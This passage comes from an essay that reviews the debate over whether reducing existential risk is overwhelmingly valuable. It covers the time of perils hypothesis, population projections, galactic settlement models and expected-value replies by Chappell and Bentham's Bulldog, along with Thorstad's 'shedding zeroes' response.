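But if all risk disappeared after this century, the original $18 to $50 would be correct, because everyone who survived would get the full million years. How serious both mistakes are therefore depends on whether this is a time of perils. Ignoring later risks may be a reasonable approximation if humanity is about to become safe and a terrible one if it is not.

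Thorstad's third complaint is that such calculations assume humanity will have as many people as its resources can support. Births have been falling in most countries even as those countries grow richer. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill had imagined ten billion people per century for 500 million years, which gives 5 × 10¹⁶ people.

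In Mathers's discussion, Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last for ever, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He added that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no organised group clearly opposes this. Thorstad had already answered the fertility argument, noting that births are falling in high-fertility groups too and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. Neither side can confidently predict much about births thousands of years from now. The projection is a poor guide to how many people there will be, though it is a good reason not to treat the maximum population as the expected one.

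Population growth still matters even if humanity settles space faster. Thorstad adapted a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity eventually spreads through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending on survival is better than spending on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. If each new colony needs a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, the risk has to be below about 0.15% per century.

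### How much a small chance is worth

In the most direct reply, *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) accepts Thorstad's mathematics but questions how confident anyone can be that the time of perils hypothesis is false. He argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, so the hypothesis can be probably false and still account for most of the expected value. He criticises Thorstad for concluding that reducing risk may not be overwhelmingly important from the claim that the hypothesis is "probably false", or that the arguments for it are "inconclusive".

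The earlier example shows how this works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% for ever. One percentage point off this century's risk is then worth

0.01 × 100v + 0.99 × 0.05v = 1.05v

or 21 times as much as under constant risk alone. The hypothesis contributes more than half of the value as long as its probability is above about one in 2,000.

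Bentham's Bulldog made a similar reply to the paper on moral mathematics. If there is a 10% chance that a state with almost no risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity before it gets there, the value of preventing a catastrophe is divided by 100. Starting from Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives, Bentham's Bulldog concludes that this reduction hardly matters, even with another factor of 100 for doubts about population.

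Thorstad answered both replies in December 2025 in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He accused them of assigning a convenient probability to a claim without giving enough evidence for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, he argued, such as a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

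He then split the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will stay low without exception for a million years or more. He did not think it obvious that all four together should be given a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works, using 1% as an illustration, and that a time of carols was far less credible than a time of perils. His point about expected value is sound, so Thorstad needs to show more than that a time of perils is unlikely, but it does not establish what probability to assign.

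A probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵ seems very hard to defend. Thorstad's argument is aimed at people who already accept the first of the four claims, so only the other three can lower their estimate. If they gave each of those a one in five chance, assuming the previous ones were true, the result would be 0.8%. The claims also support one another, since whatever made the risk fall so far might well keep it low. Humanity's long survival suggests a natural risk well below 1% per century, so low risk has a precedent, though not in the presence of very powerful technology. Ruling out that combination almost completely requires more confidence in one's reasoning than such a difficult subject allows.

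Thorstad's other reply, which he calls "shedding zeroes", is harder to dismiss. Each doubt takes some zeros off the value of reducing risk, and the case for reducing it may survive any one doubt but not all of them together. Dividing by 100 for doubts about the time of perils would reduce the 10⁸ lives in Bostrom's cautious calculation to 10⁶, and dividing by another 100 for doubts about population would reduce them to 10⁴. Doubts about whether the future will be good, whether the work will succeed, and whether morality requires adding up lives at all would reduce the number further.

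An estimate of 10⁵² could be cut by many orders of magnitude and still be large, but few people would trust it as much as the cautious estimate. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and suggests that the expected value may be infinite. A commenter replied that every other action would then have infinite expected value too, since it would also leave some chance of an infinite future. If so, comparing expected values no longer helps anyone choose between actions.

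The exchange also leaves out how much reducing near-term risk raises the chance of reaching existential security, which matters for practical decisions. Vasco Grilo observed in Mathers's discussion that people often estimate the value of the future by multiplying that chance by the value of what follows, but that he knew of no model of how reducing near-term risk changes the chance. Preventing one disaster may only postpone extinction until the next. If a government stopped a pandemic that would have killed everyone, and humanity became safe ten years later, the government would have saved the whole long future, but if the risk stayed at 20% per century, it would have gained humanity an average of about five more centuries.
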